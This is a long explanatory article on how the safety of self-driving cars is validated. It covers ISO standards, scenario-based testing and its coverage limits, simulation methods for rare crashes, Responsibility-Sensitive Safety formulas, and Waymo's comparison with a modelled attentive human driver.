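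No test can show that the unknown unsafe area is empty. A scripted test covers only a scenario that somebody has already thought of. Unscripted driving can turn up surprises, but a long drive without one shows only that they are rare. Even rare surprises can add up. Suppose 1,000 different triggering conditions each make the car fail once every 100 million miles. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles will have about ten failures, nearly all from different conditions. If the engineers fix the cause of each one, about 990 conditions remain, and the failure rate has fallen by only 1%.

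New scenarios can also appear after testing, for example when a new type of delivery robot starts using the streets, and a software update may require retesting scenarios the car has already passed. ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, rather than proof that none remain.

Engineers can learn more from limited testing by testing a car's parts separately. Werling and colleagues consider a car with a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar. The car brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses her once and the third misses her twice. After allowing for the small sample, they calculate a chance of about 1.1 in 100,000 that the combined system misses her. Supporting the same estimate by testing the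 whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy rain blinded two of them together in one encounter in 10,000, the true risk would be about ten times the calculated one, and 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their full method includes a study of how failures depend on one another. That study matters more than the voting formula in a city, because a parked van can hide a pedestrian from all three sensors at once.

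### Learned detectors and complete driving systems

A car usually recognises pedestrians with a machine-learning model trained on examples. No line of the model's code describes a pedestrian, so a code review can't reveal that the training examples included few wheelchair users at night. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) addresses this kind of component. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a format it uses to issue guidance sooner than a full standard. The document covers both inadequate outputs from an AI component and errors in the component's hardware and software. According to ISO, the subjects of a draft included safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, protective system design and the evidence for a safety argument.

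For the pedestrian, this means checking whether the training and test images include enough people of different heights, in different clothes, in rain and in the dark. This is a real addition to the older standards, but Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the limit on risk for the whole car into an error rate for the detector. They say this groundwork is missing for Level 3 and above. It is difficult because two detectors with the same error rate per image can pose very different risks to the pedestrian. A detector that examines ten images a second can miss her in one of them without any harm, but if it misses her in 20 images in a row, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres without detecting her.

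ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083) covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, including the choice of acceptable risk, the design and testing of the system, and the safety case, which is the structured argument that the system is safe enough. This technical specification was published in April 2025 and replaced a 2020 technical report. Companies can use it alongside ISO 34502 on test scenarios, IEEE 2846 on assumptions about other road users and UL 4600 on safety cases.

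ISO/TS 5083 also covers the period after release, including maintenance, software changes and the organisation of a robotaxi service. The pedestrian could be hit because a depot worker failed to clean a camera or because an update brought back the glare problem, and a standard limited to design would do little to prevent either. But the document exempts any system that was in use or under development before its publication in April 2025. The most relevant standard therefore does not apply to the robotaxi fleets that were already carrying passengers by then, which are the fleets with the most time on the road.

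All four documents are due to change. ISO's record for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* shows that the third edition of ISO 26262 was still a working draft when a comment period closed on March 3, 2026. UL, which sells testing and certification, wrote in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that it did not expect the edition to be released before 2027. ISO 21448 has been marked for revision since October 14, 2025, and a project for its successor is under way. ISO marked its 2025 specification on automated driving for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publishing it. It marked the document on AI for revision on February 10, 2026, but has abandoned two preliminary projects to replace it.

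### What the law requires and what a certificate shows

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Schildbach explains that ISO 26262 is not itself law in the United States or the European Union, but that it can matter a great deal in a lawsuit. EU manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. Some countries, including Germany, exempt manufacturers that can prove the defect was unavoidable given the state of technology at the time, and lawyers look to ISO 26262 as a record of that state. In American courts, following the industry's best practice strengthens a manufacturer's defence.

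Approval rules, like the standards, refer to unreasonable risk, but Nolte and colleagues note that neither the UN regulation for Level 3 cars nor the EU's 2022 rules define "risk" or "safety". The ISO standards define both terms, so an approval authority has good reason to consult them when deciding what a good demonstration of safety looks like.

A certificate for ISO 26262 normally means that an assessor has checked a particular product or development process against the standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), some requirements concern technical features, while others are meant to demonstrate an organisation's capability. The standard does not address how well a system performs when working normally. A certificate can therefore support the claim that a broken brake controller won't leave the car without brakes, but it can't show how often a car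 without faults fails to detect a pedestrian.

Certificates for individual parts show even less about the car. A supplier can develop a computer without knowing which vehicle it will go into, and sell it with a safety manual that states the assumed conditions of use. The carmaker then has to check that its design meets those conditions. Even if every part has a certificate, the combined system can still fail to protect a pedestrian, for example if the camera sends its warning later than the braking software was designed to receive it.

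### Should the standards set a number?

A company can follow all these documents and still have to decide for itself how safe its car should be. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", but neither specifies who makes that judgment. Betschinske and colleagues list several principles that ISO 21448 allows a manufacturer to use, including a positive risk balance and reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which depends on what further improvements would cost. Two companies could apply different principles to the same car and arrive at different risk limits.

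The usual method also considers hazards one at a time. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), another paper by Koopman and Widen, describes how the car industry in practice reduces each hazard until none is unreasonable by itself. But if a car had 100 hazards that each caused deaths at 1% of the human rate, it would kill as many people per mile as human drivers do. Werling and colleagues conclude that the existing standards alone cannot validate a system at Level 3 or above. They say ISO 21448 suggests that companies divide an overall risk limit among the components but is vague about how to do so.

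Defenders of the process-based approach can reply that nobody could verify a fixed safety level in advance, so no driverless car could be released if a standard set a maximum death rate and demanded proof first. For example, ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer skip the normal development process for a component that has proved itself in use, but for level D the observed incident rate must be below one per billion hours. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles amount to about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour, roughly 1% of a billion hours.

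Although that is a good argument against demanding proof about deaths in advance, it is a weak argument against setting any number. A few million miles of driving are enough for a rough check of injury rates. Many manufacturers will also have chosen a numerical limit already, because ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion and a number is the most natural form for it. If they had to publish that limit before releasing the cars, regulators could object that it was too lax and later compare it with the number of pedestrians the cars hit.

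## How are test scenarios chosen, and how much of a city do they cover?

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe specific traffic situations and test how well the car handles them on a track or in simulation. They can run an encounter in ten seconds that a fleet might not meet on the road for years. The results depend heavily on which situations the engineers choose, because a city produces more situations than anyone can write down.

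### From a sentence to a test

Engineers write test scenarios at the three levels of detail set out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the car turns left at a junction with no green arrow, and a cyclist comes straight on from the opposite direction". A logical scenario gives ranges of values, such as a cyclist's speed of 10 to 35 km/h and a distance of 10 to 60 metres from the point where the paths cross. A concrete scenario fixes every value. Only a concrete scenario can run as a test, and it also needs a pass criterion, the rule for deciding whether the car's response was good enough.

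Small changes in a scenario's values can decide the outcome. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to turn and clear the cyclist's path. A cyclist 25 metres away at 20 km/h arrives after 4.5 seconds, half a second after the car has cleared. At 25 km/h she arrives after 3.6 seconds, and they collide unless one of them reacts.

Tests of this one left turn could vary six quantities: the cyclist's speed, distance and position in the lane, the car's speed, and the length and speed of the queue the cyclist is riding past. Ten values for each give 1 million concrete scenarios. Adding four kinds of weather and three kinds of light raises the total to 12 million. Adding a pedestrian on the crossing at the exit, with ten possible speeds and ten starting points, raises it to 1.2 billion. At ten seconds each, these scenarios would take about 380 years of simulated driving. Halving the steps between the values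 of the first six quantities would multiply that by 64. These figures assume that the cyclist never reacts to the car.

### Where the scenarios come from

Since nobody can run them all, developers draw on four main sources, and each has its own gaps:

| Source | What it offers for the left turn | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert analysis | Deliberate combinations, such as a cyclist behind a queue in low sun | How often they happen, and whatever the experts did not think of |
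| Driving logs | Real speeds and gaps, and how common they are | Rare events, and streets where nobody recorded |
| Crash records | Ways in which people really got hurt | Near misses, unreported crashes and mistakes that only a computer would make |
| Generated variations | Large numbers of difficult cases | Anything outside the generator's model of traffic |

*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that scenarios experts derive from a structured description of traffic may not resemble real life, while a catalogue that machine learning extracts from recordings can be only as complete as the recordings. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe European projects that link separate scenario databases, because each usually covers a limited area and uses its own format. The linked databases cover more streets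 but still lack any event that was never recorded in one of them.

Crash records are hard to use directly as test scenarios, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The records are sparse, cover some types of crash much better than others, and come in forms as different as police-style categories and video. Few contain complete paths for everyone involved. Scenario generators can produce any number of crashes, but these are often unrealistic. In two earlier generators that Peng and colleagues tested, the other driver mostly kept accelerating into the collision, whereas people in real crashes usually brake.

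CrashSim, a system from Peng and colleagues, combines ordinary recorded city traffic with reconstructions of real crashes. It finds a crash that resembles the recorded situation and adapts the crash's timing to the new street. It also uses US statistics to keep the mix of crash types realistic. The team used it to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, which showed the differences between five driving planners more clearly than ordinary traffic did. This is a clear improvement in realism, but the scenarios are still based on crashes that human drivers had, so they could miss failures by driverless cars at junctions where people almost never fail.

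Test scenarios should include common situations as well as difficult ones, as Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend. In a study cited by a paper discussed below, more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Foreseeable and preventable

ISO 34502, the standard on test scenarios that grew out of joint work by Japanese carmakers, offers a more systematic way to choose them. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), engineers build critical scenarios by combining risk factors from three stages of driving: perception, planning and control. For the left turn, a queue of cars could hide the cyclist (perception), she could speed up as the car starts to turn (planning), and wet leaves could lengthen the car's braking distance (control). Engineers can work through these combinations without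 waiting for them to appear in a log.

For motorways, the method produces a short list of disturbances from other traffic: a vehicle cuts in, cuts out to reveal something ahead, approaches too fast from behind or slows down in front. It leaves out reversing and U-turns because it assumes that everyone behaves reasonably, which is a fair simplification on a motorway. In a city, delivery drivers often do both, and a comparable list would also need to cover cyclists, pedestrians, buses and people getting out of parked cars.

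The standard's critical scenarios are meant to be reasonably foreseeable, and the car should avoid a collision in them or at least limit the harm. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping similarly prohibits the system from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines both terms numerically. A scenario is foreseeable if drivers meet it more often than some threshold. A collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human would avoid it, which the method estimates by simulating such a driver many times. The method can then identify the speeds and distances at which the driver is likely enough to avoid a collision that the car should be expected to avoid it too.

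The foreseeability threshold has the same weakness as the exposure ratings in ISO 26262, because a scenario looks rarer when it is described more narrowly. A left turn across a cyclist is plainly foreseeable, but one across an unlit cyclist overtaking a stopped bus in heavy rain may fall below the threshold. Any threshold should therefore apply to broad categories that include the rare variants.

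### Adding up the risk

A list of passed tests doesn't give a level of risk, because some scenarios happen constantly and others once in a lifetime. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how to combine them. For each scenario, engineers multiply its exposure (how often the car meets it) by the chance of a crash and by the severity of the crash, and then add up the results over the whole operational design domain (ODD):

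risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × severity)

Here is the sum for three scenarios, with invented numbers:

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash per encounter | Chance that a crash seriously injures someone | Serious injuries per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 50,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.05 |
| Left turn across a cyclist | 2,000 | 1 in 1 million | 20% | 0.40 |
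| Pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked van | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Total | | | | 1.05 |

The rarest scenario contributes most of the risk, and its exposure is the hardest to measure because a month of driving logs might contain only a handful of examples. If pedestrians actually step out 200 times per million miles, the total rises to 6.45, about six times the calculated risk, even though the car is no worse at avoiding them. The sum also omits any scenario that nobody listed, however dangerous it is.

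*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) tries to avoid the exposure problem by measuring the volume of possible scenarios that are dangerous for a car, regardless of how likely each one is. That may be enough to rank two cars, and the paper argues that for highly automated cars the ranking is approximately the same as one that accounts for likelihood. But a regulator can't use this measure to estimate how many people a fleet will injure, because it gives common and rare dangers the same weight.

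### What coverage measures count

Developers often report what percentage of the operational design domain their scenarios cover. Calculating that percentage requires dividing traffic into a finite list of categories. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tested several coverage measures on more than 40,000 km of driving by cars and trucks, which drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. They used ten categories of scenario and 18 tags for details such as the position of a nearby vehicle. One measure checks whether every tag appears often enough in every category, and with a minimum of ten appearances, coverage was 100%.

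Another measure is the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario. With ten scenario categories, this was about 75%. When de Gelder and colleagues considered adding an eleventh, for a car with no vehicle ahead of it, coverage rose to 100%, even though the change added no recordings and no knowledge of how a car would behave in the recorded situations.

Such measures are still useful for finding gaps. A coverage table will quickly show, for example, that a company has recorded 500 left turns but none in the rain. But the motorway data scored 100% even though it contained no cyclists, because no category or tag required one. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage of a chosen list from completeness, which would mean that the list omits nothing important, and they leave measuring completeness to future research.

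Coverage depends just as much on how detailed the list of scenario classes is. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments from about 1,100 hours of simulated driving. On a coarse list that considered only pedestrians, the segments covered more than 90% of the relevant classes. On the full list, which combined all the features, 3,702 classes never appeared. On another partial list, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for about three-quarters of the segments, so more driving would mostly have repeated those common classes.

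Statistics can put an upper limit on how common an unseen scenario category might be. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. If a category makes up one in 100,000 scenarios, a developer needs about 300,000 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and more to be confident of seeing every category that rare. The calculation assumes that the sample comes from the streets where the car will drive, and that somebody will recognise a new category when it appears.

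Little research addresses whether a set of test scenarios is complete. Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker for *From Research to Practice* (2026). The practitioners ranked completeness among their two most pressing problems in testing end-to-end systems, which use learned models to turn sensor data into driving. Song and colleagues selected 17 relevant papers from 1,389, of which 16 were about generating critical scenarios and one was about completeness. The practitioners liked that paper's approach but still didn't know what coverage target to set, how much coverage they could achieve, how to measure it or what it would prove about safety. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes meaningful coverage as an open problem.

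### Making rare crashes common

Even a well-chosen scenario takes a great many runs if crashes in it are rare. Suppose the car's chance p of hitting the cyclist is 1 in a million per encounter. If engineers simulate ordinary encounters and count the crashes, the number of runs they need to estimate p to within 20%, with 95% confidence, is:

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

That comes to about 96 million runs, of which only about 96 end in a crash.

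Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous behaviour more common in simulation and then correcting for it. Suppose the car can hit the cyclist only if she suddenly speeds up as the car starts to turn. Real cyclists do this in one encounter in 10,000, and the car then hits them 1% of the time, which gives the same overall chance of 1 in a million. If the engineers make the simulated cyclist speed up every time, 1% of runs end in a crash. Putting 0.01 into the formula gives about 9,500 runs, roughly a ten-thousandth of the original number. The engineers then count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash, which brings the estimate back to 1 in a million.

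Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the general rule. Each simulated crash x counts with the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that sequence of events in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation. In the cyclist example, the weight is always 0.0001 divided by 1. In realistic traffic it varies from run to run, so the saving is usually smaller.

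The method is mathematically sound, but it depends on an estimate of P(x). If cyclists actually speed up in one encounter in 1,000, the true chance of a crash is 10 in a million. The simulation will still estimate it at 1 in a million, with a confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. The interval measures only random variation in the simulated runs, so it doesn't include the tenfold error. Running 100 times as many simulations would narrow the interval to within 2% of the estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

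Longer encounters can make this worse, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the model overstates the probability of each of 20 successive choices by 10%, it overstates the probability of the whole sequence nearly sevenfold. The altered simulation must also give every kind of crash some chance of occurring. If the car could hit a cyclist who keeps a steady speed, the simulation above would never produce that crash, because its cyclist always speeds up, and reweighting can't account for a crash that didn't happen in any run.

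### Searching for failures

Developers can also use simulation to search for failures. Adaptive stress testing, first applied to an aircraft collision avoidance system, uses a learning algorithm to find the most likely way for a system to fail. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The algorithm controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It lost points for unlikely actions and many more for ending a run without a collision. The car was a simple model that ignored anyone not yet in the road, and the algorithm found collisions that depended on this flaw. This method produces plausible examples of failures, which help engineers fix the system but don't show how often those failures would occur.

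In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to estimate a crash rate with fewer simulation runs. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves at selected moments, and made the training practical by discarding the 99.3% of time steps in which nothing critical was happening. In a test on 400 metres of two-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to reach a set precision, while simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000. Crashes occurred in about 0.3% of the accelerated runs and about 0.000016% of the ordinary ones, and the two crash-rate estimates agreed after reweighting. On a model of a busy German roundabout, the reduction in runs was again more than 2,000-fold. The agreement between the estimates shows that the method gives the same answer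 as a much longer simulation of the same traffic, but it doesn't show whether that traffic resembles a real street.

Most early tests of these methods used simple driving models, which fail easily. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with Torc Robotics to test two of the methods on the company's commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary simulations, while the commercial planner crashed in none of 2,000.

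After training, adaptive stress testing caused crashes in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which uses a diffusion model to generate sensor errors, caused nine crashes in 300 runs. The second result is probably more useful, because the diffusion model's error sequences were more varied and much more likely to occur, while adaptive stress testing kept finding variations on one pattern. Warner and colleagues judged that four of the nine crashes were physically unavoidable and that the planner was at fault in the other five. Neither percentage is a real-world crash rate, and the sensor errors came from an assumed upper limit, not from measurements of a real truck. But the diffusion method found five faults that 2,000 ordinary runs had missed, which is a good result for about four hours of simulation, plus the training.

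### Testing a whole system in city traffic

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete recent public example in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They combined a test of known scenarios with a search for unknown ones, and applied both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's urban test track. The test of known scenarios covered 14 driving skills. For each skill, they used real traffic data to choose cases of low, medium and high risk, ran every case three times and failed the system if it had a single collision.

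Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. It hit no one on a marked crossing, but it hit people crossing elsewhere in 79% of runs. The unprotected left turn, tested in 91 cases, led to a collision in about 2.6% of runs, so Autoware could easily have passed a shorter test. Liu and colleagues report that the types of crash they tested made up 63.3% of all crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. Like most coverage measures, this figure is limited because one set of left-turn cases can't represent every way a left turn can go wrong.

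For the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of junctions and roundabouts in simulated traffic, where selected vehicles behaved dangerously more often than real ones do. After reweighting to correct for this, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate that Liu and colleagues used. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier study of the same system, estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate it used. More than half of the apparent improvement relative to human drivers came from raising the human benchmark from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

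The laps also exposed faults that a list of scenarios would probably have missed. At one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after changing its path to avoid a vehicle that was edging in, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, the car stopped during a left turn on a green light because it predicted that another driver would run a red light. Testers would have been very unlikely to derive either scenario from human crash records.

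The roundabout bug also casts doubt on the 95% confidence claimed for each skill that a system passes in the first test. That confidence depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and for the cut-in example Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure in those similar cases to zero. But a fault that appears only at one precise position can lie between two tested cases.

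The estimated crash rate depends on uncertain assumptions about how often drivers make each kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues adjusted these frequencies until the simulated drivers' crashes resembled local records, reaching 2.93 crashes per million miles against a real rate of 3.00. But a different mix of mistakes could produce the same total for human drivers and a very different total for Autoware, which was especially bad at handling vehicles that failed to give way. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact position of every road user, so the test could not include cases where the car failed to see a cyclist.

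## How good must the car's response be to pass?

Liu and colleagues failed Autoware on a driving skill if it had a single collision in any test of that skill. A no-collision criterion can fail a car that drove well or pass one that drove badly, although it is the obvious choice and the easiest to check. A car waiting at the back of a queue can do almost nothing about a driver who runs into it from behind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car with others ahead, behind and on both sides. No action can guarantee its safety, and the only way to rule out such situations is to stay off the road.

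If a test checks only whether the car itself hits anything, the car can pass even when it causes someone else's crash, for example by swerving around a pedestrian and forcing a cyclist into the path of a bus. The test also treats a bump at walking pace and a fatal impact as the same failure.

A better criterion has to specify which collisions the car should have avoided. One approach is to write rules for careful driving and check whether the car followed them. Another is to model a good human driver and check whether the car did at least as well.

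### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, wrote a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. A car that follows the rules may still be in a crash, but it should never cause one, and it should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says the rules are meant to guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

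The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the driver ahead brakes hard, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The car in front brakes by at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

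Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The car behind speeds up to 11 m/s and covers 5.25 metres before it starts to brake, then covers another 15.1 metres while braking. The car in front stops within 6.25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore about 14.1 metres.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the car behind must brake by at least b, once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. But the distance depends heavily on the assumed values:

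| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 22.8 m |
| Car behind brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 9.1 m |
| Car behind brakes by at least 8 m/s² | 6.6 m |
| Car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| Car in front can stop instantly | 20.4 m |

A developer who promises that its car will always brake as hard as the one in front can more than halve the gap between them. A shorter gap is appealing in a city because other drivers are tempted to move into a 14-metre gap at 36 km/h, and the car then has to slow down to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming other drivers can brake very hard makes the rule safer but holds up traffic, so they want regulators to set the values.

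IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out the kinds of assumption such models need to make about other road users, including how hard the car in front might brake. It leaves the values open, so two companies could follow it and still keep very different following distances. The proof is sound, but a regulator relying on it still has to check the values used in it.

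RSS also addresses swerves that avoid one crash but cause another. If another driver makes a mistake, the car must try to avoid a collision when it can, but only if the manoeuvre follows the RSS rules towards everyone else nearby. This is an advantage over counting only the car's own collisions, which misses crashes it causes between other road users.

### Pedestrians and hidden areas

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same ideas with different values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider someone standing in a residential street, with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². She could cover 25 centimetres while speeding up during the response time and another 25 while stopping, so the car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from where she was standing. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the formula yields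 only about 5 with the same values.

The rules also depend on who has priority. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the sidewalk. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. RSS does not hold the car responsible for hitting her if she steps out too late for it to stop.

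Hidden areas are harder to handle. To keep traffic moving, RSS lets the self-driving car rule out "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden road user moving faster than some limit. The car may assume that a child behind a parked car won't suddenly cut into its path.

The safe speed for the car depends heavily on how fast a hidden pedestrian is assumed to move. Suppose she comes into view 2 metres from the car's path. She reaches it in 1.67 seconds at a walk of 1.2 m/s, or in 0.67 seconds at a run of 3 m/s. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop before she gets there only if it was going no faster than about 29 km/h for the walker, or 4 km/h for the runner. A regulator who assumed that hidden children run rather than walk would therefore slow traffic past a row of parked cars from a fairly normal speed almost to a halt. RSS usefully makes this assumption explicit,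 but it doesn't show which pedestrian speed is the right one to assume.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with NIEON, a model of a human driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Real drivers sometimes look away, so the model sets a higher standard than average human driving, at least for emergency reactions.

Simpler models give the human a fixed reaction time. But people react quickly when a car shoots out of a side street and more slowly when one drifts gradually out of its lane. NIEON allows for this by measuring how long it takes for the danger to become clear. Analysts mark when the surprising event starts and when the evidence of danger is complete, and call the interval between them the ramp-up time. Waymo then fits a straight line to data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

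response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

With an invented intercept of 0.4 seconds and a slope of 0.7, the response comes after 0.54 seconds if the danger takes 0.2 seconds to become clear, and after 1.8 seconds if it takes 2 seconds.

The modelled driver then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds, or brakes while swerving left or right. Waymo simulates all three responses and counts the best outcome. This favours the modelled driver, because a real driver has to choose a direction without knowing the outcome.

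*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo turns the NIEON model into a pass criterion. Waymo takes scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and groups them by type, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. The car must match or beat NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. It must do so in each group, across all scenarios with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

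A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of a serious injury reaches 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. The threshold for children is lower because the injury model doesn't account for their age. Waymo also uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists, so the car has to match a human who reacts faster when it might hit one of them.

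Grouping the scenarios is reasonable, since no car could beat the best of three human responses every time. But a car can pass a group despite hitting someone NIEON would have avoided, if it compensates in other scenarios. Kusano and colleagues also leave out any later crash that the car's evasive move causes among other road users, because estimating it would require predicting how those people would react. A swerve that sends a cyclist under a bus could therefore still count as a success. This omission is serious on a crowded street, and RSS handles this problem better.

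Waymo chooses the intercepts itself. Kusano and colleagues say that the company keeps making its targets stricter. But a regulator using the test would still need to know the intercepts, because a slightly slower modelled human could turn a fail into a pass.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested both the car and the model on real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or why. After excluding crashes that Waymo's system couldn't represent, such as those on roads with higher speed limits, the team had 72 crashes left. They replaced one original driver at a time with the Waymo system, which gave 91 simulations.

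In 52 simulations, Waymo's car took the place of the road user whose surprising action had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes by driving normally. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's surprising action. Three of these were rear-end crashes that it could do nothing about. It avoided 20 more without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. That left 16 emergencies in which to compare the car with NIEON:

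| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |
| Avoided with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Avoided at intersections | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The car's advantage comes mainly from responding sooner. The modelled human hadn't started to brake or swerve before impact in three of its six collisions. But the car avoided only two more collisions than the modelled human, both involving left-turning vehicles. The study can't show which is better at avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, because neither hit any.

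The comparison also leaves out much of what makes a driver careful, because NIEON, the modelled human driver, takes over only when the emergency begins and starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car. In one case, the original driver had been going slightly below the speed limit, while Waymo's car approached at the limit. NIEON started at the higher speed, reacted too late and had a higher risk of serious injury than the original driver had in the fatal crash.

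Scanlon and colleagues say that the comparison covers only the response to an emergency, that NIEON does not model how drivers deal with areas they cannot see, and that a separate model of avoiding emergencies would be useful. In their results, normal driving prevented 20 of the 36 avoidable crashes in which the car had to respond to someone else, and emergency manoeuvres prevented 12, so a test against NIEON measures the smaller part of the benefit.

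### Who is competent and careful?

Kusano and colleagues note that ISO 34502 gives an example of how to turn the UN's "competent and careful human driver" into a test. Under this test, the car should prevent any accident that a reference model of such a driver would prevent. Competence and care are different abilities. The NIEON model's quick reactions mostly reflect competence, while slowing down before a hazard appears reflects care.

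In its February 2026 comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports objected that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. This matters especially in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly investigates after the vehicles are on the road. Without an agreed measure, a company could declare its car equivalent to a careful driver, and NHTSA would have no clear test to dispute the claim. Consumer Reports also wants independent assessment of safety claims. In its 2024 survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to show that a driverless car detects people and objects as well as a human does. Such a test would be much easier to define than a test of careful driving.

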